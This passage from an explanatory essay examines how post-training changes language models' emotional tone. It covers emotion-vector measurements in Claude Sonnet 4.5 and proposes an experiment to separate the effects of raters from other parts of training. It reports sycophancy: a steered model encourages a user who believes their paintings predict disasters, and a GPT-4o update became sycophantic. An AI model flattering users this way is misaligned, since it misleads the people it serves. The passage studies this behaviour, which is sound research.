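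Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the errors, though their experiment tests neither. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so models may learn the conflict from human text. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness, which would be the opposite of favouring muted text.

### Emotion inside a trained model

Researchers can also look for changes in tone inside a model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

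For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that represents one emotion. Finding an emotion vector does not imply that the model feels anything.

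They then measured how strong each pattern was just before the assistant replied to a range of prompts. After post-training, the patterns for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were stronger, while those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were weaker. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the assistant's tone in general.

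This is a shift towards lower arousal but not neutral valence, because gloom is unpleasant. In one example, a user calls the assistant basically perfect. Before post-training, the model replies that it is flattered. Afterwards, it replies that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable", which is less cheerful but still expresses emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues think that training may have pushed the assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. Strengthening the model's "happy", "loving" or "calm" patterns made it more sycophantic. With a stronger "loving" pattern, for instance, it encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Weakening the same patterns made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

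Training a model not to flatter people could therefore make it less warm as a side effect, even if raters like warmth. The study can't confirm that this happened, because it only compares the model before and after all of post-training. It doesn't separate the effects of human votes from those of AI feedback, example answers or safety training, and it includes no data on raters' preferences.

### An experiment to separate the causes

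To find out how much raters contribute, researchers would need to change one part of training at a time. They could take a single base model and train copies of it on example answers, using a warm set for half the copies and a calm set with the same content for the other half. Each copy would then get one of five kinds of further training:

1. None.
2. Human votes: People choose between ordinary pairs of answers, which may differ in tone.
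3. Tone-matched votes: The same people choose between answers that editors have rewritten to have the same tone, so their votes can reflect only content.
4. AI votes: An AI model judges the ordinary pairs.
5. Constant reward: Every answer gets the same score.

The last condition would test Krasitskii and colleagues' explanation. Because changing would not raise its reward, the model should stay close to its starting point at every value of β. If its text still became flatter, the cause would be something in the training procedure rather than anyone's preferences.

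Researchers could repeat the experiment with and without safety training, but they would need to leave out any system prompt about style. People should label emotion, hedging and formality separately, because one part of training might make answers calmer while another adds caveats.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers express emotion after it has learned from the examples, and the share falls to 18% after training on human votes but only to 26% after training on tone-matched votes. Differences in tone between the answers would account for 8 points of the 12-point drop. The remaining 4 points would come from preferences about content or from the training itself, and the constant-reward condition would help distinguish these two causes.

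Even the 8 points would not prove that raters like calm text, because they might have chosen the calm answers for being more accurate. A follow-up test could ask a new group from the same pool of raters to choose between calm and warm versions of the same answers.

A large developer could do much of this with its existing tools. OpenAI already tests many small changes to training separately before combining them. But each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, and the company thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The experiment would therefore need to include some models with several changes at once.
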